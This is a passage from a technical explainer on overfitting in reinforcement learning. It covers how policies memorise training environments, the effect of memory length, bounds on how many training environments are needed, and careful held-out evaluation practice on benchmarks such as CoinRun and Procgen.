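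A developer should not try to drive it to zero, either. Garcin and colleagues describe an inspector on an assembly line who must accept good parts and reject faulty ones. The share of faulty parts differs between levels, so even a perfect sequence of decisions carries some information about the level. An overfitted inspector instead learns that three objects on the line mean level 1, and that in level 1 the triangle is faulty.

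### Trading on tomorrow's prices

The same problem arises in investment, where a policy that recognises a price path from training can use what it learned about that path's later prices, even though it receives no future prices as input. *Deep Empirical Risk Minimization in finance* (Reppen and Soner, 2022) studies networks that choose investments from current market data and are trained on a fixed set of recorded or simulated price paths. A small investor doesn't move prices, so a developer can calculate how any policy would have done on each path.

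In one of their examples, a producer sees the first part of demand, sets production, and then sees the rest. The aim is to match total demand exactly. If a first demand of 41.3 was followed in training by a second demand of 20, a large enough network can learn to produce 61.3 whenever the first demand is 41.3. It does this for every training path and so gets an almost perfect score on the training set, even though the second demand is unpredictable.

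Reppen and Soner prove the general result for training sets in which no two paths have the same value at the same time step. As the network grows, its best training return approaches the average return of an investor who knows each training path in full before acting. They prove this by assigning the ideal action to every observed value and using the fact that a large enough network can approximate any such assignment. On new paths, the policy is still limited to what an investor without foresight can achieve, and it usually does worse.

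The experiments used a problem whose optimal policy could be calculated. Performance was measured as the guaranteed payment that the investor would value as much as the gamble. With 100 stocks, 100,000 training paths and early stopping, the trained policies beat the true optimum by about 10% in training and fell about 14% short of it on new paths. Without early stopping, the training advantage had grown to 30% after 200 passes through the data, and performance on new paths had collapsed in some runs. The policies were within 1% of the optimum on both sets when there were only 10 stocks, or when there were 100 stocks and two million training paths.

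These policies can identify the path from the returns of 100 stocks on a single day, without remembering past prices. In a game where many levels share the same screen, a policy needs the history to identify the level. Reppen and Soner found that overfitting increases with the number of stocks even when they hold the number of network parameters constant, which is consistent with more detailed observations making the paths easier to tell apart.

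### How much history to keep

A developer can limit recognition by limiting memory. In the tunnel game with bushes, a policy that remembers only the last few frames still remembers a fall that has just happened but has forgotten the earlier bushes. It can reach the full population return of 0.8 but cannot recognise a level by its bushes. If the useful observation came first and the bushes came just before the junction, the policy would forget the useful observation and remember the bushes.

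François-Lavet, Rabusseau and colleagues (2017), in *On Overfitting and Asymptotic Bias in Batch Reinforcement Learning with Partial Observability*, treat the choice of memory as a trade-off. Their learner has a fixed sample of trajectories from a single POMDP, rather than a sample of environments. They split its loss in return, relative to the optimal policy, into two parts. The asymptotic bias is the loss that would remain with unlimited data because the memory leaves out something useful. The overfitting error is the additional loss from having limited data.

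Suppose the belief computed from the shortened history never differs from the belief computed from the full history by more than ε, summed over all states. François-Lavet and colleagues prove that the bias is then at most 2εR/(1 − γ)³, where R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. Forgetting the bushes adds no bias, because they give no information about the pit and so the belief stays the same.

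The overfitting error depends on how many different histories the policy can distinguish. A deterministic policy picks one action for each of these histories, so with |A| actions and m distinguishable histories there are |A|^m possible policies. In a POMDP with five observations and two actions, a policy that sees only the current observation distinguishes 5 histories. If it also remembers the previous observation and action, it distinguishes 50, and remembering one more step raises this to 500. The number of possible policies grows from 32 to about 10^15 and then to about 10^150.

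François-Lavet and colleagues prove a bound on the overfitting error that grows roughly with the square root of m/n, where n is the number of sampled transitions for each combination of history and action. To keep the bound constant at 95% confidence when histories lengthen from two observations to three, the learner needs about eight times as many transitions per combination. There are also ten times as many combinations, so it needs about 80 times as much data in total. François-Lavet and colleagues describe both bounds as loose and recommend choosing the memory length by testing on held-out data.

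Its experiments show the same pattern at a smaller scale. On 50 randomly generated POMDPs with five states, the learner used one, two or three observations and between 2 and 5,000 trajectories. One observation worked best with few trajectories, and the best history length increased with the amount of data. Neural networks overfitted less than policies computed from simple counts, but they still overfitted more with longer histories.

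A second test more closely resembled training on replayed environments. A controller managed a house's solar panels, battery and hydrogen store, using a history of consumption and production to anticipate demand and weather. François-Lavet and colleagues trained it on one year of data and changed how much real variety that year contained by replacing parts of each season with copies of other parts, which kept the year about equally long. On an unseen year, a short history did better when the training data had little variety and a long history did better when it had more, so repeating the same weeks was no substitute for training on different ones.

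### Newer memory designs

Recent work has moved from how long a policy should remember to what it should remember. *Beyond Sliding Windows* (2025) trains a policy to choose which four observations to keep. In one test, a robot arm has to reach a goal that is visible only briefly before it moves again. After a million training steps, the policy with selective memory succeeded more often than policies that remembered the last four observations or the full history. It still performed well after changes to how long the goal stayed visible and how often it moved, while LSTMs and transformers given the full history fell to 0% success. The short training may explain part of that failure, since a full history is also harder to learn from.

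A policy can score low on new environments because its memory captures too little or because it has overfitted to the training environments. *Memo* (2025) separates these causes by plotting training and validation performance together. If the training score is low too, the memory is not capturing enough, whereas a high training score with a low validation score indicates overfitting. The paper trains transformers that compress their past into a small number of summary tokens. Their task is to search for objects, and validation uses new scenes and trials four times as long. A model that wrote its summaries at fixed intervals scored lower in training than a model with random intervals scored in validation, so memorising the training scenes cannot explain the result.

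A fixed-size memory can also work better on long tasks. *Remember Less, Adapt Longer* (2026) trained on tasks of at most 500 steps and tested on tasks eight times as long. The designs it compared did about equally well at the training length. On the longer tasks, a transformer that kept overwriting a fixed-size summary maintained its performance, while designs whose memory kept growing got worse. But on a task that involves finding a key and then a door, the fixed-size design recovered from a change of layout in only about a third of layouts. These tests measure generalisation to longer tasks, and a policy can fail them without having memorised any level.

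A policy that remembers its full history doesn't have to memorise its training environments. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) uses recurrent policies that condition on the entire history to navigate indoor scenes. It builds on an earlier result by Wijmans and colleagues, in which a policy of this kind navigated unseen scenes almost perfectly after 2.5 billion steps of training.

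## Deciding how many training environments are enough

The number of training environments a developer needs depends on what the policy can remember, because a policy that can remember more has more ways to recognise the environments it trained on. For a finite class of policies, a short calculation gives a number of training environments that is always enough. That number is usually far higher than necessary, but the formula shows which quantities matter.

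### A bound for a finite class of policies

Take a single policy that the developer fixed before drawing the training set, and suppose its returns lie in a range of width B. Its empirical return is the average of N independent numbers, one per environment, each with mean J(π). Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about such averages, limits the chance of a large error:

P(|Ĵ(π) − J(π)| > ε) ≤ 2 · exp(−2Nε²/B²).

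Training searches a whole class Π, so the estimate has to be accurate for every policy in it. The chance that at least one estimate is off by more than ε is no larger than the sum of the separate chances, which is 2|Π| · exp(−2Nε²/B²). This step is the union bound. Setting the sum equal to a small probability δ and solving for ε gives

ε = B · √(ln(2|Π|/δ) / (2N)).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every estimate is then within ε of the truth. As we saw earlier, the regret of the empirical maximiser is in that case at most 2ε, so

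regret ≤ B · √(2 ln(2|Π|/δ) / N).

Tamar and colleagues state this bound for the class of all deterministic policies that use the history, which contains a Bayes-optimal policy. For a smaller class, the bound limits the regret relative to the best policy in that class.

The proof assumes only that the N returns are independent, have mean J(π) and lie in a bounded range, so the bound holds whether or not the policy observes the state. Kearns, Mansour and Ng (1999), in *Approximate Planning in Large POMDPs via Reusable Trajectories*, prove a bound of the same form for an arbitrary POMDP, even one with infinitely many states. The bound also holds for a training set of independently drawn instances, because a policy's return on a random instance also has mean J(π).

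The sufficient number of environments grows only with the logarithm of the number of policies, because the developer can score every policy on the same environments. Kearns and colleagues point out that if the developer ran new simulations for each policy, the amount of simulation would grow in proportion to the number of policies.

### Three classes of policy

If returns lie between 0 and 1 and the developer wants a regret of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence, solving the bound for N gives N = 200 · ln(40|Π|). Suppose there are 100 possible observations and 4 actions.

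A deterministic memoryless policy picks one of 4 actions for each observation, so there are 4^100 such policies. A controller with four memory states picks an action and a next memory state for each of the 400 combinations of memory state and observation, which gives 16^400 controllers. A policy that uses the full history of a ten-step episode picks an action for every sequence of up to ten observations, and there are about 10^20 of those. (Its own past actions follow from the observations, and we assume that the rewards reveal nothing more.)

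| Policy class | Number of policies | ln\|Π\| | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memoryless | 4^100 | 139 | about 28,500 |
| Four memory states | 16^400 | 1,109 | about 222,500 |
| Full ten-step history | about 4^(10^20) | 1.4 × 10^20 | about 3 × 10^22 |

Raising the confidence level by cutting δ from 0.05 to 0.0005 adds only about 920 environments to each row, while halving the target regret quadruples the number in every row.

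A neural network also belongs to a finite class, because a computer stores each parameter in finitely many bits. For a million parameters of 32 bits each, the bound's guarantee requires about 4.4 billion environments. The CoinRun baseline overfitted its 500 training levels, but on new levels it still earned more than 80% as much as the policy trained on unlimited levels.

The tag example shows more clearly how loose the bound is. With 1,024 tags and three choices for each (left, right or look), the bound requires about 226,000 environments to reduce the regret to 0.1, but 4,096 independent draws reduce the expected regret to about 0.09. Part of the excess comes from the union bound, which adds up the policies' chances of error as if they never overlapped, even though two policies that differ on one tag have almost the same return. Hoeffding's inequality also contributes, because it allows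 for the largest variance that the range permits.

### An exponential number can be necessary

For policies that use the full history, the bound grows exponentially with episode length. Tamar and colleagues use the family of environments with binary identifiers mentioned earlier to prove that this growth cannot be avoided without further assumptions.

Each environment has its own T-digit binary number, and the prior is uniform over all 2^T of them. The state at step t is either 0 or 1 and nearly always matches digit t, whatever action the policy takes. After the last digit, the policy chooses between two actions, one of which earns 1 and the other 0. An arbitrary function f of the full binary number determines which action earns 1.

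A policy that computed f would read the digits, remember them and nearly always choose correctly. The empirical maximiser has learned f only for the numbers in its training set. If the developer draws 2^T environments, the chance that a given number never comes up is (1 − 2^(−T))^(2^T), which is close to 1/e, or 37%. If f has no pattern, the maximiser can do no better than a coin flip on the missing numbers, so its regret is about 0.5 × 0.37, or 0.18. The regret is about the same with ten digits and 1,024 environments as with thirty digits and a billion environments.

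Reducing the regret to 0.1 takes about 1.6 × 2^T environments, because the missing share must fall to 20%. For ten digits (T = 10), that is about 1,650 environments. The finite-class bound gives about 143,000, which is nearly 90 times too high, but both figures double with each extra digit.

This depends largely on f having no pattern. Suppose the last digit alone determines the right action. When the maximiser is given a number that was missing from training, the most likely explanation under its training set is that one digit was misread, so it acts as it would for the training numbers that differ in one digit. With ten digits, nine of the ten possible neighbours share the last digit, so the maximiser is almost always right. The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every prior, but it has little bearing on priors in which similar environments call for similar actions.

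Repeated attempts also help. If the policy can play the same environment k times in an episode, it can try one action at the end of the first round, see the reward, and choose correctly from then on. That earns at least (k − 1)/k of the best possible return with no training set. Tamar and colleagues suspect that some form of regularisation could steer training towards such policies in general, but leave this as an open problem.

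### Classes with infinitely many policies

When |Π| is infinite, the finite-class bound gives no guarantee, and a policy can overfit for any finite N. In another example from Tamar and colleagues, each environment has two levers. Each lever always gives the same reward, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 when the environment is created. The best policy tries both levers and stays with the better one. But no two environments have the same pair of rewards, so a policy could try both levers, look up the pair in a list of training environments, and pick the better lever if the pair is listed and the worse one if it isn't. After the two trials, this policy averages 2/3 per pull in training and 1/3 on new environments.

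This policy is possible only because the class can assign a lever to every pair of payments separately. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class is the largest number of situations in which its policies can produce every combination of actions, and it is infinite for the lever policies. Another class contains the policies that compute a weighted sum of the numbers they currently observe and choose an action based on whether the sum passes a threshold. This class also has infinitely many policies, but Kearns and colleagues note that its VC dimension is just the number of parameters.

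A finite dimension d helps because a class can then produce at most (em/d)^d different patterns of choices on m histories. With d = 10 and m = 1,000, that is about 10^24 patterns, compared with 10^301 conceivable ones. Two policies that make the same choices on every history that can arise in the training set have the same empirical return, so the union bound can count patterns instead of policies. (The full proof takes more care, because the histories themselves depend on the random sample.)

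Kearns and colleagues build trajectory trees to score every policy on the same data. They simulate both actions from the start, then both actions from each result, and so on to the end of the episode. Any deterministic policy follows one path through the tree. They need only a moderate number of trees, but each tree has about a million nodes for an episode of 20 steps.

Ng and Jordan's method, PEGASUS, avoids building the tree by drawing all the random numbers in advance. Each scenario consists of a starting state and a list of numbers, from which the simulator computes whichever path a policy takes. For a 20-step episode with one random number per step, 20 numbers replace the million nodes. For two actions, the number of scenarios their guarantee requires is polynomial in d, R/ε, log(1/δ) and 1/(1 − γ), whatever the size of the POMDP. Here ε is the largest error allowed for any policy in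 the class, 1 − δ is the confidence, R is the largest reward and γ is the discount factor. Statisticians call such a guarantee uniform convergence.

The theorem also covers a prior over environments, since the prior and its environments form one large POMDP. For its guarantee to hold, each scenario must include a fresh draw of the environment. The guarantee does not apply to a thousand scenarios from the same five levels, because they are not independent draws from the prior.

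In practice, far fewer scenarios can be enough than the finite-class bound requires. Ng and Jordan tested PEGASUS on a 5-by-5 grid in which the policy sees only which neighbouring squares are walls. With eight possible observations and four actions, there are 65,536 memoryless policies, and they tried them all. Over 10,000 trials, the chosen policy was good on average even with "surprisingly small numbers of scenarios", and it approached the best in the class as the number grew. For a regret of a tenth of the range of returns, the bound requires about 3,000 scenarios.

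They also trained a policy with 30 adjustable weights to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal a kilometre away, using 30 scenarios. In 500 test rides the longest route was about 1.07 km, while earlier work on the same simulator had reported routes of about 7 km. The scenarios varied the random disturbances and the starting position of a single bicycle, so we can't infer from this test how many different bicycles a policy would need to train on.

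### Why infinitely many actions need a further condition

With two actions, a simple policy class guarantees that training returns accurately estimate population returns. Ng and Jordan show that this guarantee fails with infinitely many actions, even if each policy always takes the same action.

In their counterexample, every action leads to a reward of +1 or −1 with equal chance, so every policy has a value of 0. The simulator draws a random number p between 0 and 1, and each action has its own set of values of p that lead to −1. Each set covers exactly half of the interval, but there are so many actions that, for any finite list of random numbers, some action's set contains none of them. The policy that always takes this action scores 1 in training, no matter how many scenarios the developer draws.

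Choosing that policy causes no regret, because all policies are equally good. *Sample complexity of policy search with known dynamics* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2006) constructs a case where the regret is also large. The state is a position between −1 and 1, the reward equals the position, and the policy chooses where to move next. Each policy has a finite list of starting positions. Because the policy has no memory of its own, it first moves to a position whose digits encode both where it started and its list. On its second move, it decodes the digits and goes to 1 if the start was on the list and to 0 if not, and it stays there.

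At any single step, these policies differ only by a tiny constant, so the class has the lowest possible pseudo-dimension, the usual measure of complexity for real-valued functions. Over two steps, however, a policy can single out any finite set of starts. Bartlett and Tewari prove that for every sample size and every method of choosing a policy from the sample, some distribution of starts gives an expected regret of nearly γ²/(1 − γ), which is 8.1 for a discount factor γ of 0.9.

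Ng and Jordan rule out such cases with a smoothness condition. A small change in the state or the random numbers can change the next state by at most a fixed multiple of that change, and the reward must be smooth in the same sense. The number of scenarios needed then also depends on the dimension of the state. Bartlett and Tewari instead require that the policy, the simulator and the rewards each take a bounded number of arithmetic operations. The trick with the digits fails this condition because a list can be arbitrarily long. When the condition holds, the sample size grows linearly with the number of policy parameters and does not depend on the dimension of the state. Bartlett and Tewari say the analysis extends easily to POMDPs. In *On the Generalization Gap in Reparameterizable Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2019) also fix the random numbers in advance, and derive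 bounds on the gap that depend explicitly on the smoothness of the environment, the rewards and the policy.

### Test environments from another distribution

So far, the training and test environments have come from the same prior. Liu (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of OOD Generalization in Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in 2025, extends the mutual-information bound from the previous section to the case where they do not. The learner in this analysis adapts its policy to each task. As a share of the largest possible return, the average gap between training and test is at most

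√(2D) + √(2I/N) + √(2A).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the training and test distributions, I is the information that the shared parameters hold about the training set, and A is the average information that an adapted policy holds about its own task.

More training environments shrink only the middle term. With a divergence D of 0.02 nats, the bound allows a gap of 20% of the largest return however large N is, and at 0.5 nats it allows any gap. Liu splits D into differences in the starting states, the transitions and the rewards, which a developer could use to find which part of a simulator to correct. The split multiplies the transition and reward differences by the number of steps, so a mismatch of 0.0002 nats per step reaches 0.02 nats in a 100-step episode.

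The last term makes the bound hard to use even without any shift. In the tunnel game, a policy that has located the pit has about 0.67 nats of information about its level, which makes √(2A) 1.16. The bound therefore gives no useful guarantee for this policy, even though it has learned exactly what it should.

Liu also considers training on a broad set of tasks for use on a narrow subset. The bound can get worse if the developer adds tasks but none that resemble the target. *Out-of-Distribution Generalisation with Sequence Models in Offline Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a related conclusion. It bounds the regret on a test task by the largest regret on any training task plus 2L times the distance from the test task to the nearest training task, where L limits how fast returns can change with distance. A larger model can reduce only the training-regret term.

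That result relies on the strong assumption that returns change smoothly from level to level for every policy that uses the history. A policy that recognises levels by their bushes can earn 1 in one level and −1 in another that differs only in its bushes. For the assumption to hold, those two levels would have to count as far apart, and every new arrangement of bushes would then be far from the training set.

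### Guarantees about a single environment

Some bounds use the same vocabulary but answer a different question. PAC-Bayes bounds replace the number of policies with a divergence. The developer chooses a reference distribution over policies before seeing the data, training produces another distribution, and the bound grows with the divergence between them. If the reference distribution gives equal weight to |Π| policies and training picks one of them, the divergence is ln|Π|, the quantity in the finite-class bound. (A reference distribution learned from earlier tasks can make the divergence smaller.)

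*Entanglement as a Structural Complexity Axis* (2026), which studies policies built from quantum circuits, applies such a bound by treating each training environment as one independent sample. With 200 environments, a divergence of 100 nats and 95% confidence, the average population return could be lower than the average training return by up to about half the range of possible returns.

*PAC-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Trains Generalizable Policies* (Zitouni, Hennequin and colleagues, 2026, first posted in 2025) instead uses trajectories from one MDP as its sample. It computes a guaranteed lower limit on the return during training with Soft Actor-Critic, a common algorithm for continuous control. Because the steps within a trajectory depend on each other, the margin grows with the square root of the mixing time, the number of steps the process takes to forget where it started. On HalfCheetah,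 a simulated running robot, the limit became informative within 100,000 steps and kept tightening as the policy improved.

This certificate applies only to new episodes with the same robot on the same ground. Collecting more trajectories makes it tighter but does not extend it to a robot with a heavier leg. A claim that a policy "generalises to unseen data" may refer to new episodes or to new environments, so developers should check which is meant.

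### Doubling the training set

None of these bounds gives a usable number for a large network, so a developer has to find N by experiment. The developer sets some environments aside, trains a policy on a first batch of others, and measures its return on both sets. The developer then doubles the training set, trains a new policy from scratch, and measures again on the same held-out environments. If training compute is proportional to N, the smaller runs together use less compute than the largest one.

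Larger training sets may need more training steps, so stopping training too early can make it look as if extra environments don't help. It also helps to repeat each size with several different training sets, at least at the small sizes, because a gain smaller than the variation between repeats is weak evidence that the extra environments helped.

The gain in return from the last doubling of the number of training environments, N, gives a rough estimate of the remaining regret. If regret falls in proportion to 1/√N, as in the finite-class bound, the remaining regret is about 2.4 times that gain. If it falls in proportion to 1/N, the remaining regret equals the gain. So if the last doubling added 0.02, adding more environments may raise return by 0.02 to 0.05 in total.

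A flat stretch can also be misleading. We can calculate the whole curve for the tag example with 1,024 tags, independent draws and a policy that looks whenever a tag is new to it:

| Training environments | Training return | Return on new environments | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| 1,024 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| 2,048 | 0.94 | 0.71 | 0.22 |
| 4,096 | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.11 |
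| 8,192 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.02 |
| 16,384 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.00 |

As the number of training environments grows, the return on new environments falls at first. This is because with few training environments most tags are new and the policy correctly looks, but it tends to guess when it has seen a tag once or twice. The curve is flat between 1,024 and 2,048 environments. A developer who stopped there would get a return of 0.71, whereas eight times as many environments would have given 0.90.

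A large gap between training and held-out return is the sign of a false plateau. The expected regret of an empirical maximiser is at most its expected gap, so a gap of 0.22 leaves room for a large improvement, while a gap of 0.02 does not. It is therefore safer to stop adding environments when the held-out curve is flat and the training return has fallen to meet it. If the two meet at a disappointing return, more environments will not help much, and the developer should look for a better optimiser or a policy class with more useful memory.

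## Measuring the gap on environments held back from training

Developers use held-out returns to decide whether to collect more environments, but these returns are estimates, and careless measurement tends to make the gap look smaller than it is. To avoid this, the developer has to set some environments aside before training starts and leave them unused until the policy is finished.

### Splitting by environment

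The test set has to contain environments that were not used in training, because new episodes of the training environments do not reveal overfitting to them. In the tunnel game with bushes, a policy that has memorised its five levels can score 1 on a thousand new episodes of those levels and only 0.12 on new levels. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, likewise warns that new episodes with the same kitchen, objects and camera do not show that a policy works anywhere else, and that a random split of episodes can leave the same scenes and instructions in both the training and test sets.

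Developers usually split simulated environments by splitting the seeds that generate them. *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality in Reinforcement Learning Generalization* (2019) points out that a policy can overfit either to the random numbers of its training instances or to the environments themselves. A developer can distinguish the two by also testing the policy on the training environments with fresh random numbers. Any drop in return from the training instances to this test comes from memorised random numbers, and any further drop on new environments comes from fitting the training environments themselves.

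The held-out environments need to be split into a validation set and a test set. A developer uses the validation set to choose settings, such as the learning rate, and to choose among checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. The test set stays unused until those choices are final. *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) searches for a better reward function using only the returns from the validation environments, then runs the final test on other environments with different masses, friction or gravity. Even without any other data from the validation episodes, the search can still fit its choices to the returns, so those returns cannot also serve as the final result.

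The final comparison runs the same policy, with its weights fixed, on the training and test environments. The policy's memory works normally within each episode and starts the next one empty. The returns logged during training are a poor substitute because they average over many successive versions of the policy. Keshari (2026), in *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?*, checked the code of twelve projects that use Procgen. Eleven of them test on held-out levels, and six of those eleven report running averages of this kind.

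The rule for choosing actions also has to be the same on both sets. A trained network usually outputs a probability for each action, and the program can either sample from these probabilities or always take the most probable action. Keshari found that the same weights scored 5.93 on held-out levels of the Procgen game Miner with sampled actions and 0.60 with the most probable ones. Choosing actions uniformly at random scored 1.17.

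### How many test environments

The same formula as for the empirical return gives the error of a test score. With variance σ_env² between environments and σ_ep² within them, the mean over M test environments with k episodes each has variance

σ_env²/M + σ_ep²/(M·k).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) derives the same formula for tests of language models, where questions correspond to environments and repeated answers to the same question correspond to episodes.

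Suppose σ_env is 0.3, σ_ep is 0.4, and the developer can afford 400 test episodes.

| Test environments, M | Episodes in each, k | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0.070 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.036 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.025 |

The right-hand term of the formula is the same in every row because M·k is always 400, so only the number of environments makes a difference. With a fixed number of episodes, it is therefore best to play each environment once. If obtaining a new environment takes c times the resources of running an episode, the best k is (σ_ep/σ_env)√c. For c = 10, that is about four episodes per environment.

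The standard error should be computed from M averages, one for each environment's episodes. A common mistake is to treat all 400 episodes as independent, which gives a standard error of about 0.025 in every row. If environments come in families, such as ten levels built on one map, each family should contribute a single average. On a reading test where many questions share a passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated as if the questions were independent.

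The measured gap has a slightly larger standard error than the test score because the training score is also noisy. If the developer runs the policy in all N training environments, the training score's only noise comes from variation between episodes. With 200 training environments and two episodes in each, the training score has a standard error of 0.02, and the gap measured against 400 test environments has a standard error of 0.032.

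Two policies being compared should be tested on the same environments. With 400 environments and one episode each, the difference between two policies tested on separate sets of environments has a standard error of 0.035. If the policies' expected returns have a correlation of 0.8 across environments, using the same environments for both reduces this to 0.030.

### The best of twenty checkpoints

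Suppose training produces 20 checkpoints that all have the same population return. The developer runs each on the 400 test environments and reports the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 0.025. The largest of 20 independent normal errors is on average 1.87 standard errors above zero, so the reported score is on average about 0.047 too high.

That figure is close to the worst case, because errors on a shared test set are rarely independent. If each environment is equally hard for all 20 checkpoints, their scores differ only because of episode noise, and the inflation falls to 0.037. On a small test set of 20 environments with one episode in each, independent errors would inflate the best score by much more, 0.21.

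Inflation in the test score reduces the measured gap by the same amount, so a real gap of 0.047 could go undetected. Choosing the checkpoint on the validation set removes this bias because errors in the test score then do not affect the choice.

How much tuning on the test set matters in practice is less clear. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained 36,000 image and text classifiers and compared choosing among 30 settings on the test set with choosing on a validation set. Choosing on the test set raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10, a large image benchmark, and by 1.3 to 2.8 points on a small language benchmark. In 35 of 40 cases, the increase was smaller than the variation between runs. Tuning every model on the test set did not change which model was best on each benchmark, but when only one model was tuned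 this way, it gained at least one place in 18 of 40 cases.

So if everyone tunes on the test set, a leaderboard's ranking may still hold, because the inflation in scores can cancel when methods are compared. It does not cancel when measuring one method's gap. The evidence also comes from supervised models tuned by random search, whereas reinforcement learning often has fewer test environments and noisier training.

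Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, found that the best hyperparameters can depend strongly on the random seed, and recommend using different seeds for tuning and for the final result. *Reinforcement Learning via Advantage Guidance* (2026) does this, tuning on four seeds and then retraining on ten new ones. But on one of its benchmarks, it tunes on two of the five tasks in each group and reports results on all five, including the two used for tuning. The new seeds guard against choosing settings that did well in tuning by luck, but the settings may still suit the tuning tasks better than the others.

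### Repeating the training

The error formula applies to a single trained policy. A claim about a training method must also account for random variation between training runs and between sampled training sets, which more test episodes cannot reduce.

In *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues trained five policies on CoinRun, each on a newly drawn set of 1,000 levels, and tested each policy for 10,000 episodes. The policies solved 84.8% of new levels on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points between runs. Testing noise alone would account for about 0.4 points. The average of the five runs is therefore uncertain by about one point, and a million test episodes would hardly reduce that uncertainty.

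In a later comparison of network designs, Cobbe and colleagues used the same 500 training levels for every run. The spread between those runs reflects the randomness of training but not the random choice of levels, so it may understate the uncertainty about how a design would do if trained on another 500 levels. Drawing a new training set for each run includes both sources of variation in the spread.

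### CoinRun and Procgen

Most reinforcement-learning benchmarks tested a policy on its training environment when Cobbe and colleagues introduced CoinRun. They trained each policy for 256 million steps, on either a fixed set of 100 to 16,000 levels or an unlimited supply. Test levels came from the same generator, which has about four billion seeds, so nearly every test episode used a new level. They ran a similar experiment on RandomMazes, where the policy observes only a 9-by-9 patch of a larger maze and uses an LSTM to retain information from earlier observations.

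| Training levels | CoinRun: new levels solved | CoinRun: gap | RandomMazes: new levels solved | RandomMazes: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 66.6% | 32.8 | – | – |
| 500 | 80.3% | 18.9 | – | – |
| 1,000 | 84.8% | 12.9 | 68.1% | 24.0 |
| 4,000 | 95.9% | 1.8 | 77.8% | 15.2 |
| 16,000 | 97.8% | 0.3 | 87.5% | 11.7 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| Unlimited | 98.3% | −0.2 | 99.4% | −0.5 |

The gaps in the table are in percentage points. The mazes needed about 16 times as many levels as CoinRun to bring the gap below two points. Memory may be part of the reason, but the games differ in other ways too. The CoinRun policies in the table had no memory and got their speed from a marker on the screen. Cobbe and colleagues report that recurrent networks and stacked frames generalised less well on CoinRun.

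Simpler tasks need far fewer environments. Zhang, Ballas and Pineau (2018), in *A Dissection of Overfitting and Generalization in Continuous Reinforcement Learning*, used 100 test seeds and found that about ten training seeds were enough for Acrobot, a two-link pendulum that must swing itself up. Five were enough for a robot arm throwing a ball into a box. When the arm had to pick the right one of five boxes, the agent still overfitted with 100 training seeds.

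Procgen extended the CoinRun experiment to 16 games. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, trained on sets of 100 to 100,000 levels and found strong overfitting to small sets in almost every game. Closing the gap took as many as 10,000 levels. Because repeating this experiment for every new method takes too much compute, they recommended a single training set of 500 levels, or 200 in the easy version. They chose a size near the point where generalisation begins, so the standard protocol tests methods where the gap is usually large and gives little idea of how they would do with 10,000 levels.

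They also trained policies on levels in a fixed order, where success leads to the next level and failure ends the episode. In most games the policies became competent at the first several levels, but testing them on levels in random order showed that they had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

In many of the games, the training return rose as the training set grew beyond a certain size. Mak and colleagues showed that an exact maximiser's training return cannot rise on average as the set grows, so the optimiser must have fallen short of the maximum on the smaller sets. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a varied set contains easier levels where the agent can learn skills useful in the harder ones.

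### Evaluations in 2025 and 2026

In recent work, such as *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), researchers have mostly kept the Procgen split and mainly changed what they measure alongside the two returns.

Keshari argues that every gap should be reported with a random floor, which is the return of a policy that chooses actions uniformly at random on the same levels. Measuring it takes minutes. In Heist, a game of keys and locks, policies trained for 25 million steps had a return of 6.94 on the training levels, against a floor of 3.54. On held-out levels their return was 3.00, against a floor of 3.15, so the training had produced no measurable skill on new levels.

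Keshari also recommends fixing the random draw of test levels and choosing the statistical tests in advance. Procgen draws a different subset of levels each time unless the developer sets a seed. When Keshari compared two network designs on Heist with three draws, the p-value for the difference in held-out return ranged from 0.028 to 0.27, so whether the difference was significant depended on the draw.

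Evaluations of language-model agents have also started to draw test environments from explicit distributions. *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents* (Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) uses a program to rewrite a code repository at random without changing what the code does. Each agent runs several times on the original and on the rewritten versions, since one failure might be chance. The share of problems solved fell by up to 6.7 percentage points on the rewritten versions, and the fall was significant in 6 of 16 combinations of model, agent software and benchmark.

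*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) questions whether a held-out split is informative enough. It compares a language model trained on the training tasks with one trained directly on the test tasks. With supervised training the second model did much better on the test, but with reinforcement learning the two were nearly equal. The paper concludes that unseen test tasks are no longer a sufficient check. A near-zero difference is also what successful learning would look like if both sets came from one prior, so the result does not show that the test score is wrong. It does suggest that such a test leaves little room to distinguish better methods, or to predict performance on tasks of another kind. (Test tasks may also have leaked into a language model's earlier training data.)

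### What the two returns indicate

As in *Memo*, a high training return with a low held-out return indicates overfitting. In an extreme case from *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018), policies trained on one level of a Zelda-like game came close to the maximum score on that level but often scored lower than random play on others.

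If both returns are low, overfitting is not the main problem. Keshari's policies for Dodgeball earned about 1.7 on training levels and 1.1 on new ones after 8 million steps, in a game where the maximum is 19. The gap is only 0.6 because the training return was so low. Regularisation would be the wrong response here, but longer training or a better optimiser might help.

The policy may also lack information. In an example from *The Principle of Unchanged Optimality*, a simulated robot cannot observe the strength of gravity, so a memoryless policy cannot choose the best action for both strong and weak gravity, however long it trains.

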